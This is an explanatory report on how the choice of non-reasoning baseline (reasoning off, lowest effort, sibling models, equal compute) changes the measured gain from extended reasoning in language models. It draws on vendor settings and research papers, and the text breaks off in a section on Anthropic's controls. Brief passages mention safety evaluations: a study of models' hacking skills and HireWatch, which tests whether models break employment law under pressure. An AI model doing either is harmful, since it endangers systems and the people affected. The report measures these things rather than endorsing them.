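# Choosing non-reasoning baselines when measuring the effect of extended reasoning in language models

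## What is a non-reasoning baseline, and why does the choice matter?

A non-reasoning baseline is a test condition in which a language model answers without extended reasoning. Researchers compare the model's score in this condition with its score when it does reason, and treat the difference as the effect of reasoning. Models such as Claude, Gemini and those behind ChatGPT can write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn it up, down or off. Because this reasoning takes time and money, people want to know how much it improves the answers. The measured improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Researchers use the term for several quite different conditions, and for one well-known model, switching from one to another makes the measured effect six times as large.

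### Tokens, reasoning tokens and kinds of model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and appends it. Each step takes roughly the same amount of computation, whether the next token is a comma or the solution to an equation. A model that must answer immediately can therefore do little computation on its answer. Writing out intermediate results first lets it do more, and it can use those results in every later step.

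For years users got this benefit by asking a model to show its working in the answer, a practice known as visible chain of thought. Developers now train models to do the working unprompted, usually in a separate stage before the visible answer. The tokens produced in that stage are called reasoning tokens. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 first divides 1071 by 462, then 462 by the remainder, and so on down to 21, before it begins its reply to the user. Even simple questions can use many reasoning tokens. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Flash uses 886 reasoning tokens, out of 1,525 tokens in all, on the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0.

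Users seldom see this text in full. Anthropic returns a summary at most, and OpenAI hides the raw reasoning. Both companies still bill for the reasoning as output. OpenAI says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

The possible comparisons depend on how a vendor packages reasoning. OpenAI at first sold it as a separate model, o1, alongside the non-reasoning GPT-4o. Two such models have different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a comparison between them mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference in how OpenAI built them. A hybrid model avoids this problem because the same weights can answer with or without the reasoning stage. Together AI, a company that hosts models for others to use, offers an on/off field for its hybrids. It also hosts models that it lists as "reasoning only", for which the field cannot turn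 reasoning off. In this report, a model is always-on if users cannot turn its reasoning off, even if they can reduce it. Hybrids permit the cleanest comparison of the three, but *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) showed that reasoning behaviour often leaks into the non-reasoning mode.

Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though each model supports only some of them. The level influences how much a model reasons but doesn't fix the amount, and at any given level OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks. Anthropic also has a mode called adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason at all. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, a model at low effort skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at high effort it almost always reasons. *Reasoning*, a page in the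 manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on prompts they judge easy, even at the higher levels. A model may therefore skip reasoning on some questions in a "reasoning" condition, and it may still do some reasoning in a "non-reasoning" one.

### The reasoning gain

The quantity that most comparisons report is the reasoning gain, *G*:

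*G* = *S*(reasoning) − *S*(baseline)

*S* is the score on a fixed set of tests, and *G* is in the same units as that score, such as percentage points or index points. *G* has no meaning until the researcher names the baseline. Two people can test the same model on the same questions and correctly report very different gains if they use different baselines.

GPT-5 is a good illustration, although OpenAI has replaced it several times since releasing it on August 7, 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their vendors, published *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) the same day, with results for all four of GPT-5's effort levels. Each score is an index built from eight tests, which cover general and scientific knowledge (MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam), programming (LiveCodeBench, SciCode), competition mathematics (AIME), instruction following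 (IFBench) and reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR).

| GPT-5 effort level | Index score, August 2025 | Gain of high effort over this level |
| :- | :- | :- |
| High | 68 | – |
| Medium | 67 | 1 |
| Low | 64 | 4 |
| Minimal | 44 | 24 |

Reasoning adds 24 points when the baseline is minimal effort but only 4 when it is low effort, with the same model and the same tests. So 20 of the 24 points come from the step between minimal and low. An evaluator who used low effort as the baseline would conclude that reasoning does little for GPT-5, while one who used minimal effort would see it raise the model from about the level of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without a reasoning stage, to the top of the index. That gain required far more tokens, since GPT-5 used 82 million to complete the index at high effort and 3.5 million at minimal.

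The 24 points are a gain over very little reasoning, which may or may not equal the gain over none. "Minimal" was the lowest level GPT-5 had, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes it as giving answers "without extensive reasoning first", which could still allow a little. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5*, the tester's current page on the model, nevertheless classes GPT-5 at minimal effort as "not a reasoning model". The labels had changed eight months later, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) listed five levels for GPT-5.5, the lowest called "non-reasoning".

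Using GPT-4.1 as the baseline would have produced a gain of about the same size, because its score was close to that of GPT-5 at minimal effort. But that comparison would have measured the effect of reasoning together with everything else OpenAI changed between the two models, and the two baselines may give different results for other pairs of models.

### Who uses the gain, and for what

Ordinary users experienced the difference in performance between GPT-5's settings without choosing a setting themselves. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, as saying that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation.

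Businesses that pay by the token choose a reasoning setting, so they care about the difference between settings they might buy. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that an average task on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at max. For a buyer who would never run the model below low effort, low is a more useful baseline than zero reasoning, because the extra $2.44 pays only for the gain over low.

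Even then, you can infer little about a particular task from the average. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, call reasoning effort a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose value the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair. The buyer of reasoning can see that the model solved the task, but not whether a cheaper level would have solved it too. To find out, Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort levels on the same four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, and where more effort therefore brought no gain in success, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

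To measure what reasoning contributes to an ability, researchers want a baseline without reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters and strings, such as finding the longest string in a set. Its experiments included two hybrid models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, each run with reasoning on and off. Qwen did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one worked example. Gemma scored almost the same in both modes on four tasks where it was already close to the maximum score. *SyntaxBench* also credits reasoning for the 99.8% that a third model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, reached on one task. That inference is weaker because the model reasons by design and the study has no run of it without reasoning, so the gain can't be calculated.

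Safety evaluators want to know whether reasoning makes a model more dangerous or harder to manipulate. They use the same formula, but a positive *G* can mean a worse result. If *S* is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make a model do what the attacker wants, then a positive *G* means that attacks succeed more often with reasoning.

*CT0* (2026), a study of models' hacking skills, shows one reason to measure the gain from reasoning. Its main comparison runs every model with reasoning off, which might understate what the strongest ones can do. To check, the study reran the two largest models with reasoning at maximum effort. One, alias3-max, went from 96 to 97 of 171 subtasks, and the other, Mistral Large 4, stayed at 93, which suggests that turning reasoning off had little effect on their scores. This result is somewhat uncertain because the study made only one attempt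 per subtask, and the reasoning runs also had a higher limit on output length. The choice of score matters too. With reasoning, alias3-max completed 17 of the 40 full challenges, compared with 13 without it. That is a much larger gain than the subtask scores suggest, although with so few attempts it could be chance.

*G* can also mislead when the baseline is mislabelled. *HireWatch* (2026) examines whether models keep to US employment law when the context pushes them to break it, and compares three reasoning conditions labelled off, low and high. The change from off to low was not statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.39), but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B did shift when the pressure came from a company policy memo. However, users cannot switch reasoning off on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the smallest budget that Google's *Gemini thinking* lists for it is 128 tokens. For that model,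 "off" can at best mean very little reasoning, so *HireWatch* measures its gain over a small amount of reasoning, not over none.

### When the ideal baseline does not exist

The ideal baseline would remove only the reasoning tokens and keep everything else the same, including weights, questions, tools, and length limits. As of December 2026, nobody outside the vendor can run this baseline for several of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, because they reject any request to switch reasoning off.

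GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the same restriction. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives index scores of 57 at max effort, 55 at xhigh, 55 at high, 52 at medium and 43 at low. The largest gain an evaluator can measure from these scores is 14 points, from low to max. But Astra still reasons at low effort, and GPT-5 lost most of its points just below its own low setting. An evaluator can't tell from the published scores whether Astra would fall as steeply.

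The 14 points are a lower bound on the full gain only if Astra without reasoning would score no better than Astra at low effort. This is a reasonable guess for a broad index of hard tasks, but Qwen's results on *SyntaxBench* show that reasoning does not always raise a score.

Comparing Astra's 14-point gain with GPT-5's 24-point gain also doesn't show that reasoning now matters less, because the index has changed its tests since 2025. It kept changing after Astra came out, so the same model at max effort scored 53 in early September and 57 on the later page. Both scores used to calculate a gain have to come from the same version of a test.

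Evaluators of always-on models therefore use substitutes, such as the lowest reasoning setting the vendor allows or a different model that does not reason. Each substitute changes what *G* measures.

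## Which comparison conditions do researchers use, and what does each one isolate?

Researchers use seven main kinds of baseline. Two keep the same model and either turn its reasoning off or reduce it. The other five use a second model, so the measured gain includes the effects of other differences between the models as well as the reasoning. Several of these comparisons start from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

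| Baseline | What stays the same | What else changes | Question it answers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Same model, reasoning off | Weights and questions | Sometimes the length and style of the visible answer | What does the reasoning stage add to this model? |
| Same model, lowest effort | Weights and questions | Little, but the model may still reason | What does more reasoning add to a little reasoning? |
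| Sibling model for direct answers | Usually the base model or model family | Later training | Is the reasoning version better than the direct version? |
| Older or unrelated non-reasoning model | Questions | Size, training data, age and often the developer | Do reasoning models do better than other models? |
| Non-reasoning model that shows its working | Questions, and the presence of some working | Weights and training | Is trained reasoning better than working produced on request? |
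| Second model trained from the same base | Base model and training questions | Length of the training examples, and so the cost of training | What does training on reasoning add? |
| Non-reasoning model with equal compute | Questions and total amount of calculation | Weights, and how the model spends the calculation | Is reasoning the best use of that much calculation? |

### Switching reasoning off or turning it down

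An evaluator can isolate the effect of the reasoning stage by running one hybrid model twice on the same questions, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this for 25 model configurations and 2,415 questions about images. They changed only the reasoning control and had another model mark the answers. Reasoning improved accuracy in 24 of the 25 configurations, but the gains varied widely: 0.31 percentage points for Mimo-v2-Omni, 6.58 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.70 for GPT-5.5. Accuracy fell by 2.09 points for the remaining model, the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B.

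These figures may not carry over to other tests, because Wang and colleagues chose questions that provoke badly written answers and paid particular attention to difficult cases with reasoning off. Many models also kept deliberating in the visible answer after reasoning was turned off, so their baselines still contained some reasoning.

An evaluator can also prompt the model to answer directly. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to give only a final answer, with no explicit reasoning. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, Gemini 3 Flash still solved 50%, while GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved between 3% and 10%. Such an instruction controls what the model writes in its answer but does not guarantee that a hidden reasoning stage is off, so the evaluator has to check that separately.

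Cutting the reasoning short is a poor substitute for removing it. Su and colleagues capped each model at a fraction of the tokens it normally used. With a cap of half the normal length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when it tried to reason step by step and 53% when it answered directly. With a cap of one tenth, Gemini scored 17%, against 67% for direct answers. Using the capped runs as the baseline would therefore greatly overstate what reasoning adds. The percentages are imprecise because they come from AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year, but the differences are large.

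The lowest effort setting also keeps the weights fixed, but how closely it approximates no reasoning depends on the model. GPT-5's score fell steeply below low effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely changes. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* (September 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scores 38 at max effort, 24 at low effort with adaptive thinking, and 23 without reasoning, so its gain is 14 points over the low-effort baseline or 15 over the non-reasoning one.

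The non-reasoning run nearly matches the low-effort run, but the two differ in both reasoning and effort, because the non-reasoning run is labeled "Non-reasoning, High Effort". Sonnet 5 scores 32 at high effort with adaptive thinking, compared with 23 without reasoning. Reasoning therefore adds 9 points at high effort, and raising effort to max adds the other 6 of the 15 points. The 23 may also be an estimate, because the comparison includes no costs or component scores for that run.

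### Using a different model

Some developers train both a reasoning model and a direct-answer model from the same base, which makes the direct-answer model a natural baseline. A raw base model is a less suitable baseline because it may fail a test by not following the instructions, however well it can reason. For this reason, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared six models that had already learned to follow instructions with six of the same families and sizes that had learned to reason by distillation (training on the output of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1).

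In each pair, Alibaba or Meta made the instruction-following model with its own data and methods, and DeepSeek made the distilled model with different data. These differences can also affect the results, so the paper goes too far when it attributes any remaining difference within a pair to the reasoning patterns that the distilled model picked up from DeepSeek-R1.

The problem is worse with unrelated models. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested 19 reasoning models and 16 non-reasoning models on 201 Japanese riddles, and found accuracies of 19.25% for the reasoning models and 9.42% for the others. Newer models also did better on the riddles, and reasoning models are newer as a group, since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Some of the difference could therefore come from a year or two of general progress. The comparison is still useful to someone who has to pick a model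 and doesn't care why one is better.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) first compared o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with chat models from other companies and generations on emotional support. The reasoning models scored about 2 points lower, and the researchers concluded that training for reasoning made models worse at "warm restraint". They then switched reasoning on and off within the same model, in 11 pairs of runs, and found no effect, so they retracted the claim and kept the 2-point gap only as a difference between those particular models. Eleven pairs could miss a small effect, but the result was enough to undermine the explanation based on reasoning mode.

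A simple formula separates the two things that such comparisons mix. Let R be a hybrid model and I a separate model that answers directly. Then:

*S*(R, on) − *S*(I) = [*S*(R, on) − *S*(R, off)] + [*S*(R, off) − *S*(I)]

The first bracket is the effect of turning reasoning on while keeping the same weights. The second is the effect of everything else that differs between the models, measured when neither uses a reasoning stage. The equation holds for any scores because it only adds and subtracts *S*(R, off).

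Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hybrid scores 80 with reasoning and 55 without, and a separate direct-answer model scores 65. With reasoning on, the hybrid scores 15 points higher than the separate model and 25 points higher than it does with reasoning off. The second bracket is −10, so with reasoning off the hybrid is worse than a direct-answer model that a company could have used instead. Someone who sees only the 25-point gain would not know this. Researchers can calculate both brackets for a hybrid such as Qwen3-8B, but not for an always-on model.

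### Asking a non-reasoning model to show its working

Evaluators can ask a non-reasoning model to work through a problem in its visible answer. Both conditions then include step-by-step work, so the gain measures what a trained reasoning stage adds beyond the work any model can produce on request. This tests trained reasoning more fairly than a baseline that must answer immediately.

Asking a non-reasoning model to reason before it answers doesn't always make it a stronger baseline. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models can predict which research ideas will succeed. Telling Llama 3.1 to reason first reduced its accuracy from 30.02% to 27.38%. On a second set of questions, built by other researchers, its accuracy rose from 12.80% without reasoning to 36.29% with it. An evaluator therefore needs to run the non-reasoning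 model with and without the instruction to find the stronger baseline.

The same paper concludes that models explicitly trained to reason benefit from reasoning more reliably, but its baseline differs for each family of models. For Qwen3, the baseline was the model with reasoning switched off, and turning reasoning on gave a gain of about 5 points. For GPT-5, the comparison was between low, medium and high effort, so GPT-5 never ran without reasoning. For Llama, the comparison was between different prompts. These gains do not measure the same thing, although the conclusion may well be right.

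A baseline can also include visible working unintentionally. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models questions from a graduate economics exam and sorted the models by whether they produced separate reasoning tokens when the request did not ask for any. It notes that a model without such tokens may still reason in its answer. Unless the evaluator forbids working or checks for it, an ordinary non-reasoning model may show its working on only some questions, so its score may combine answers with and without working.

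### Training two models from one base

Researchers who train their own models can remove most of the differences between sibling models. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scale or Reason?*, first published as *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, to find out what a small model gains when it learns from reasoning as well as from answers.

Boizard and colleagues used a large hybrid model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, as the teacher. It answered every training question twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They then trained pairs of smaller models, called students, from the same Qwen2.5 base models. One student in each pair learned from the question and the direct answer, and the other from the question, the reasoning and the answer. There were five student sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, and two training sets, one with 1.3 million general examples and the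 other with 300,000 mathematical ones. Three other models judged only the final answers, by majority vote, so a wrong answer earned no credit however long its reasoning was.

The table gives the gain of the reasoning student over its direct-answer twin after training on the general examples, in percentage points.

| Type of test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
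| General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |

Reasoning raised scores most on mathematics and open-ended questions, but it lowered the smallest model's scores on general multiple-choice questions. On open-ended mathematics, a 3B student model with reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly above the 14B student without it.

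Even in this tightly controlled design, the effect of reasoning depended on the size of the model, the kind of question and the training data. After training on the mathematical examples, the 0.5B reasoning student scored lower than its non-reasoning twin on all four types of test, by 23.6 points on general open-ended questions. The 14B reasoning student scored 14.9 points higher than its twin on open-ended mathematics but 1.6 points lower on general open-ended questions. Across both sets of training data, the reasoning student scored higher in 28 of 40 comparisons.

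Boizard and colleagues say that only the format of the training examples differs within a pair. But the teacher probably gives more correct answers when it reasons, so the reasoning students may have had better answers to learn from, as well as the reasoning itself. The design also matches the number of training examples but not their length. A reasoning example is 5 to 20 times as long as a direct one, so training the reasoning students took far more computation.

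This comparison has a different purpose from switching off a hybrid's reasoning. It measures the left-hand side of the formula above with a very well-matched I, but it has no *S*(R, off), so it can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of writing out the reasoning at test time. It also covers only distillation and models up to 14B. Companies train their largest models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and the gains there could be different.

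### Giving the baseline equal compute

A reasoning model usually uses far more compute per question than its baseline, and any model given that much compute might gain part of the same advantage. The equal-compute baseline tests this by giving the non-reasoning model the same amount of compute to use in some way other than extended reasoning.

The commonest way is to sample several answers to each question and take the one that appears most often. If both conditions use the same model and each output token costs about the same, the number of votes *k* that matches the reasoning run is roughly:

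*k* = (tokens per reasoning response) ÷ (tokens per direct response)

GPT-5 uses about 23 times as many tokens at high effort as at minimal effort on Artificial Analysis' index, so a baseline with the same token budget would be the majority vote of 23 minimal-effort answers. The gain from high effort might be smaller against that baseline than against a single minimal-effort answer, but nobody can tell from the published scores.

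Voting works when a model's wrong answers vary. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different mistakes, the right answer wins the vote, but if the 60% is one repeated mistake, voting makes the model wrong every time. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared voting with more elaborate methods, such as scoring each answer and keeping the best, or having the model repeatedly revise its answer. Voting did best for both reasoning and non-reasoning models on mathematics and science tests, so it is a sensible default for this baseline. The revision methods take so much computation that they were run only once, which makes their scores less certain.

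The evidence so far suggests that voting recovers only part of what reasoning adds. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), going from one sample to eight added 3.5 percentage points for non-reasoning models and 1.1 for reasoning models on the paper's in-domain problems. With one sample, the non-reasoning models scored 84.4% to 90.2% and the reasoning models scored 94.8% to 96.4%. The average 3.5-point gain would have brought the best non-reasoning model to only 93.7%, which is below the weakest reasoning model's single-sample score.

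Reasoning models gained less from voting partly because their starting scores were high. On less familiar problems, where they had more room to improve, they gained more than the non-reasoning models did. An evaluator who allows voting for only one side will get a different result from one who allows it for both. Eight samples from a non-reasoning model use the same compute as one reasoning response only if the reasoning response is about eight times as long.

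*Reasoning Cache* (2026) matched the number of tokens when it compared two conditions on olympiad-level mathematics. One was a vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each, and the other was a single attempt that used the paper's own method to continue for 256,000 tokens. The single long attempt was significantly better, both for a small Qwen3 model and for a version of it that the researchers had trained for the method. Because both conditions included written reasoning, the result favours one long attempt over many short ones but doesn't directly test whether a model should reason at all.

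Researchers can also use the extra compute for a larger model. Boizard and colleagues care most about this comparison, which reverses much of their first result. They counted the arithmetic operations needed to train and run each student, then identified the students on the Pareto frontier, where no other student was both more accurate and used less compute. In most settings, larger direct-answer models were on or near the frontier, while smaller reasoning models were not. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7B direct-answer student was about as accurate as a 3B reasoning student and took a fifth of the compute to train. On multiple-choice questions about programming, the 7B direct-answer student did as well as the 3B reasoning student with a tenth of the compute at test time.

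Reasoning improved results enough to justify its extra compute only on open-ended questions and in student models of 7B parameters or more. The paper is not entirely consistent about these larger students. In one place it reports that no reasoning student matches a direct-answer student trained with the same compute, but in another it puts the larger reasoning students on the frontier for both training and inference compute. Its results for inference compute are clearer, and they are the relevant ones for someone choosing between trained models.

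These results are consistent with the fixed-size table. The 7B student gains 21.3 points on open-ended mathematics from reasoning, but a buyer with a fixed budget may still do better with a larger model that doesn't reason.

### Is a model's own non-reasoning mode a fair baseline?

For most questions about what reasoning does, the best available comparison is the same model with reasoning switched off. This rules out differences in size, age, developer and training data, which were enough to produce the false conclusion about emotional support. It also needs only a second run.

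A model with reasoning turned off may be an unnaturally weak baseline. A company that trains a model mainly to reason has little incentive to improve its direct answers, and the model may come to depend on the reasoning that the evaluator has turned off. The measured gain would then include the harm from removing reasoning as well as the benefit of having it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) raises a related concern about its own comparison of Claude with thinking on and off. Claude with thinking off is not the model that existed before Anthropic trained it to reason, and outsiders have no access to that earlier model.

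*Why2Speak* (2026) gives the most direct evidence of such damage. It studied a model that must decide when to intervene. Without its reasoning, the model intervened almost every time, which made it useless as a baseline for good judgement. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than deleting it. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the original ones. The content of the reasoning mattered, but part of the apparent effect came from disturbing a format the model was used to. The paper concludes that deleting reasoning overstates how much a model depends on it.

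The scores from Wang and colleagues show how this could affect a comparison between generations of models.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.66% | 69.54% | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.20% | 74.90% | 15.70 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 66.85% | 72.98% | 6.13 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 70.44% | 83.54% | 13.10 |

The gain from reasoning grew by about 7 points in both families. In the Seed models, both modes improved, and the reasoning mode improved more. In the GPT models, the score with reasoning off fell by 1.46 points, which accounts for about a fifth of the growth in the gain. With 2,415 questions, a drop that small could be due to chance, but it shows why an evaluator should report both scores and not only the difference.

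Training on reasoning need not weaken direct answers. Boizard and colleagues also trained students on a shuffled mixture of reasoning and direct examples. With 25% to 50% reasoning in the mixture, the students did better at mathematics than those trained only on direct answers, and their responses stayed short. Above 50%, they reasoned at length on everything. These students had no on/off switch for reasoning, so they are only a rough guide to commercial hybrids. Still, the results suggest that the second bracket of the formula can be positive as well as negative.

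Evaluators can check whether a hybrid model with reasoning off is a fair baseline by comparing it with a good direct-answer model of similar size and age. If the two score about the same, the off mode is probably fair. If the hybrid scores much lower, the evaluator should report the gain from reasoning over both baselines.

### How leaderboards label the conditions

Many people take their baseline from a public leaderboard instead of running their own, but leaderboard labels mix several of the conditions above. Artificial Analysis uses "Non-reasoning" for hybrid models with reasoning turned off, sometimes with an effort level attached, as in "Non-reasoning, High Effort" for Claude Sonnet 5. It also uses the label for old models that never had a reasoning mode. Its page for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, includes its standard note that "a reasoning variant may also exist", although Anthropic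 never made one. It also counts GPT-5 at minimal effort as non-reasoning.

No published test determines whether a model is labelled reasoning or non-reasoning. The list of terms in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* covers words such as "model", "endpoint" and "token", but neither of those labels. The closest thing to a definition is on a Japanese-language page, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Non-reasoning, Low)の知能、性能、料金の分析*, which describes that version as answering directly, without long chain-of-thought reasoning. According to the same page, Artificial Analysis ranks non-reasoning models only against each other, and reasoning models against both kinds. It calls Sonnet 4.6's score of 23 well above average relative to non-reasoning models at a similar price, whose median is 16.

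Artificial Analysis also uses the label to choose test settings. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, as of November 2026 non-reasoning models run at a temperature of 0, which makes their output as predictable as possible, and can write at most 16,384 tokens. Reasoning models run at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value, and can write as much as the developer allows. Two entries for the same hybrid can therefore differ in temperature and maximum length as well as in reasoning. These differences may have little effect on short questions, but the output cap could matter in long tasks.

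Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps reasoning and non-reasoning models in separate series. Since September 2024 the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The 8-point difference does not measure how much any one model gains from reasoning, because the series contain different models and developers have put much of their recent effort into the ones that reason. In its lists of individual models, Epoch AI includes the effort level that produced the score in the model's name, as in "GPT-5 mini (high)". To calculate a gain, a reader still needs a score for the same model at a lower effort level.

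## What do the vendors' lowest reasoning settings do?

Evaluators can reduce a model's reasoning only as far as its vendor's lowest setting allows. Some of these settings turn reasoning off, while others only shorten it. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let users turn reasoning off in their newest top models, though they still do in some of their cheaper ones. The cleanest baseline, with reasoning off, is therefore now available only for their weaker or older models.

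The table lists the lowest reasoning setting that each model accepts through its vendor's API. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries are current as of early December 2026, and the Google entries date from 2025. The third column gives the vendor's description of the setting.

| Model | Lowest accepted setting | Does it switch reasoning off? | Default |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Minimal | Not necessarily | Medium |
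| GPT-5 pro (October 2025) | High | No | High |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | None | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 (2026) | None | Yes | Medium |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra (2026) | None | Yes | Medium |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Low | No | Not stated in OpenAI's guide to the model |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | Low | No | Medium |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Low | No | Not stated in OpenAI's guide to the models, which recommends medium |
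| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Thinking disabled | Yes | Thinking off |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thinking disabled | Yes | Adaptive thinking, high effort |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Thinking disabled, at high effort or below | Yes | Adaptive thinking, high effort |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Thinking disabled, at high effort or below | Yes | Adaptive thinking, medium effort |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "between_tools", at high effort or below | Yes before the answer, but short updates between tool calls remain | Adaptive thinking, high effort |
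| Claude Opus 5.5 | Adaptive thinking, low effort | No | Adaptive thinking, medium effort |
| Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Adaptive thinking, low effort | No | Adaptive thinking, high effort |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Budget of 128 tokens | No | The model chooses |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 0 tokens | Yes | The model chooses |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Low | No | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Minimal | Not necessarily | High |

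### OpenAI

GPT-5's lowest level, minimal, may have left some reasoning in place. Three months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) announced a level called none, which makes GPT-5.1 "behave like a non-reasoning model". Microsoft's reference page *ReasoningEffort type* says more definitely that GPT-5.1 at none "does not perform reasoning". GPT-5.1 accepted none, low, medium and high, but not minimal.

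A gain over the lowest level therefore means something different for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.1 at none was better than GPT-5 at minimal at coding, following instructions and using search tools, despite reasoning less, and that a customer, Sierra, measured a 20% improvement on fast tool calling. If these claims are right, the gain from reasoning could shrink from one model to the next just because the baseline had improved.

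OpenAI also changed the default reasoning effort, which applies when a request doesn't set a level. The default was medium for models before GPT-5.1 and none for GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.5 it was medium again, according to *Reasoning models*, an OpenAI guide from that period. The same request with no level set would therefore have run with reasoning on GPT-5, without it on GPT-5.1, and with it again on GPT-5.5.

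OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists six reasoning levels for GPT-5.6, from `none` to `max`. An evaluator knows in advance how much the model should reason only at `none`, because the model may skip reasoning on easy prompts at the higher levels.

GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra support the `none` reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The non-reasoning baseline available for GPT-6 Sol is therefore missing in the next version, GPT-6.1 Sol, so researchers cannot compare how much the two models gain over no reasoning.

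GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject the `none` setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells customers who used `none` or `minimal` on an older model to use `low` instead. This is sensible for keeping a product fast, but an evaluator who follows the advice replaces a non-reasoning baseline with a low-effort one. On GPT-5, most of the measured gain came between `minimal` and `low`.

Other OpenAI settings can also differ between the baseline and the reasoning run:

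- **Temperature.** On the GPT-6 models, a request can set the temperature only when effort is none. An evaluator who fixes it at 0 for the baseline can't do the same for the reasoning run, so it is better to leave it unset in both.
- **Pro mode.** GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a mode that does more "model work", in OpenAI's words, before returning a single answer. It is independent of effort, and on GPT-5.6 it works with every level, including none. A baseline should use standard mode, which is the default, because pro mode would give it extra computation of an unspecified kind.
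- **Earlier reasoning.** By default, GPT-5.6 can reuse reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. If an evaluator switches to none partway through, the model may still draw on what it worked out before the switch. Starting a new conversation avoids this, as does a setting that OpenAI provides to limit the model to reasoning from the current turn.

### Anthropic

Anthropic uses two controls, while OpenAI mainly uses one. The thinking control determines whether the model can reason before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort control affects the whole response, including thinking, explanations and tool calls, and it works whether thinking is on or off.

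Low effort and thinking off are therefore different conditions. At low effort with adaptive thinking, Claude Sonnet 5 writes a shorter response but can still reason before answering a hard question. At high effort with thinking disabled, it doesn't reason first but may write a long and careful answer.

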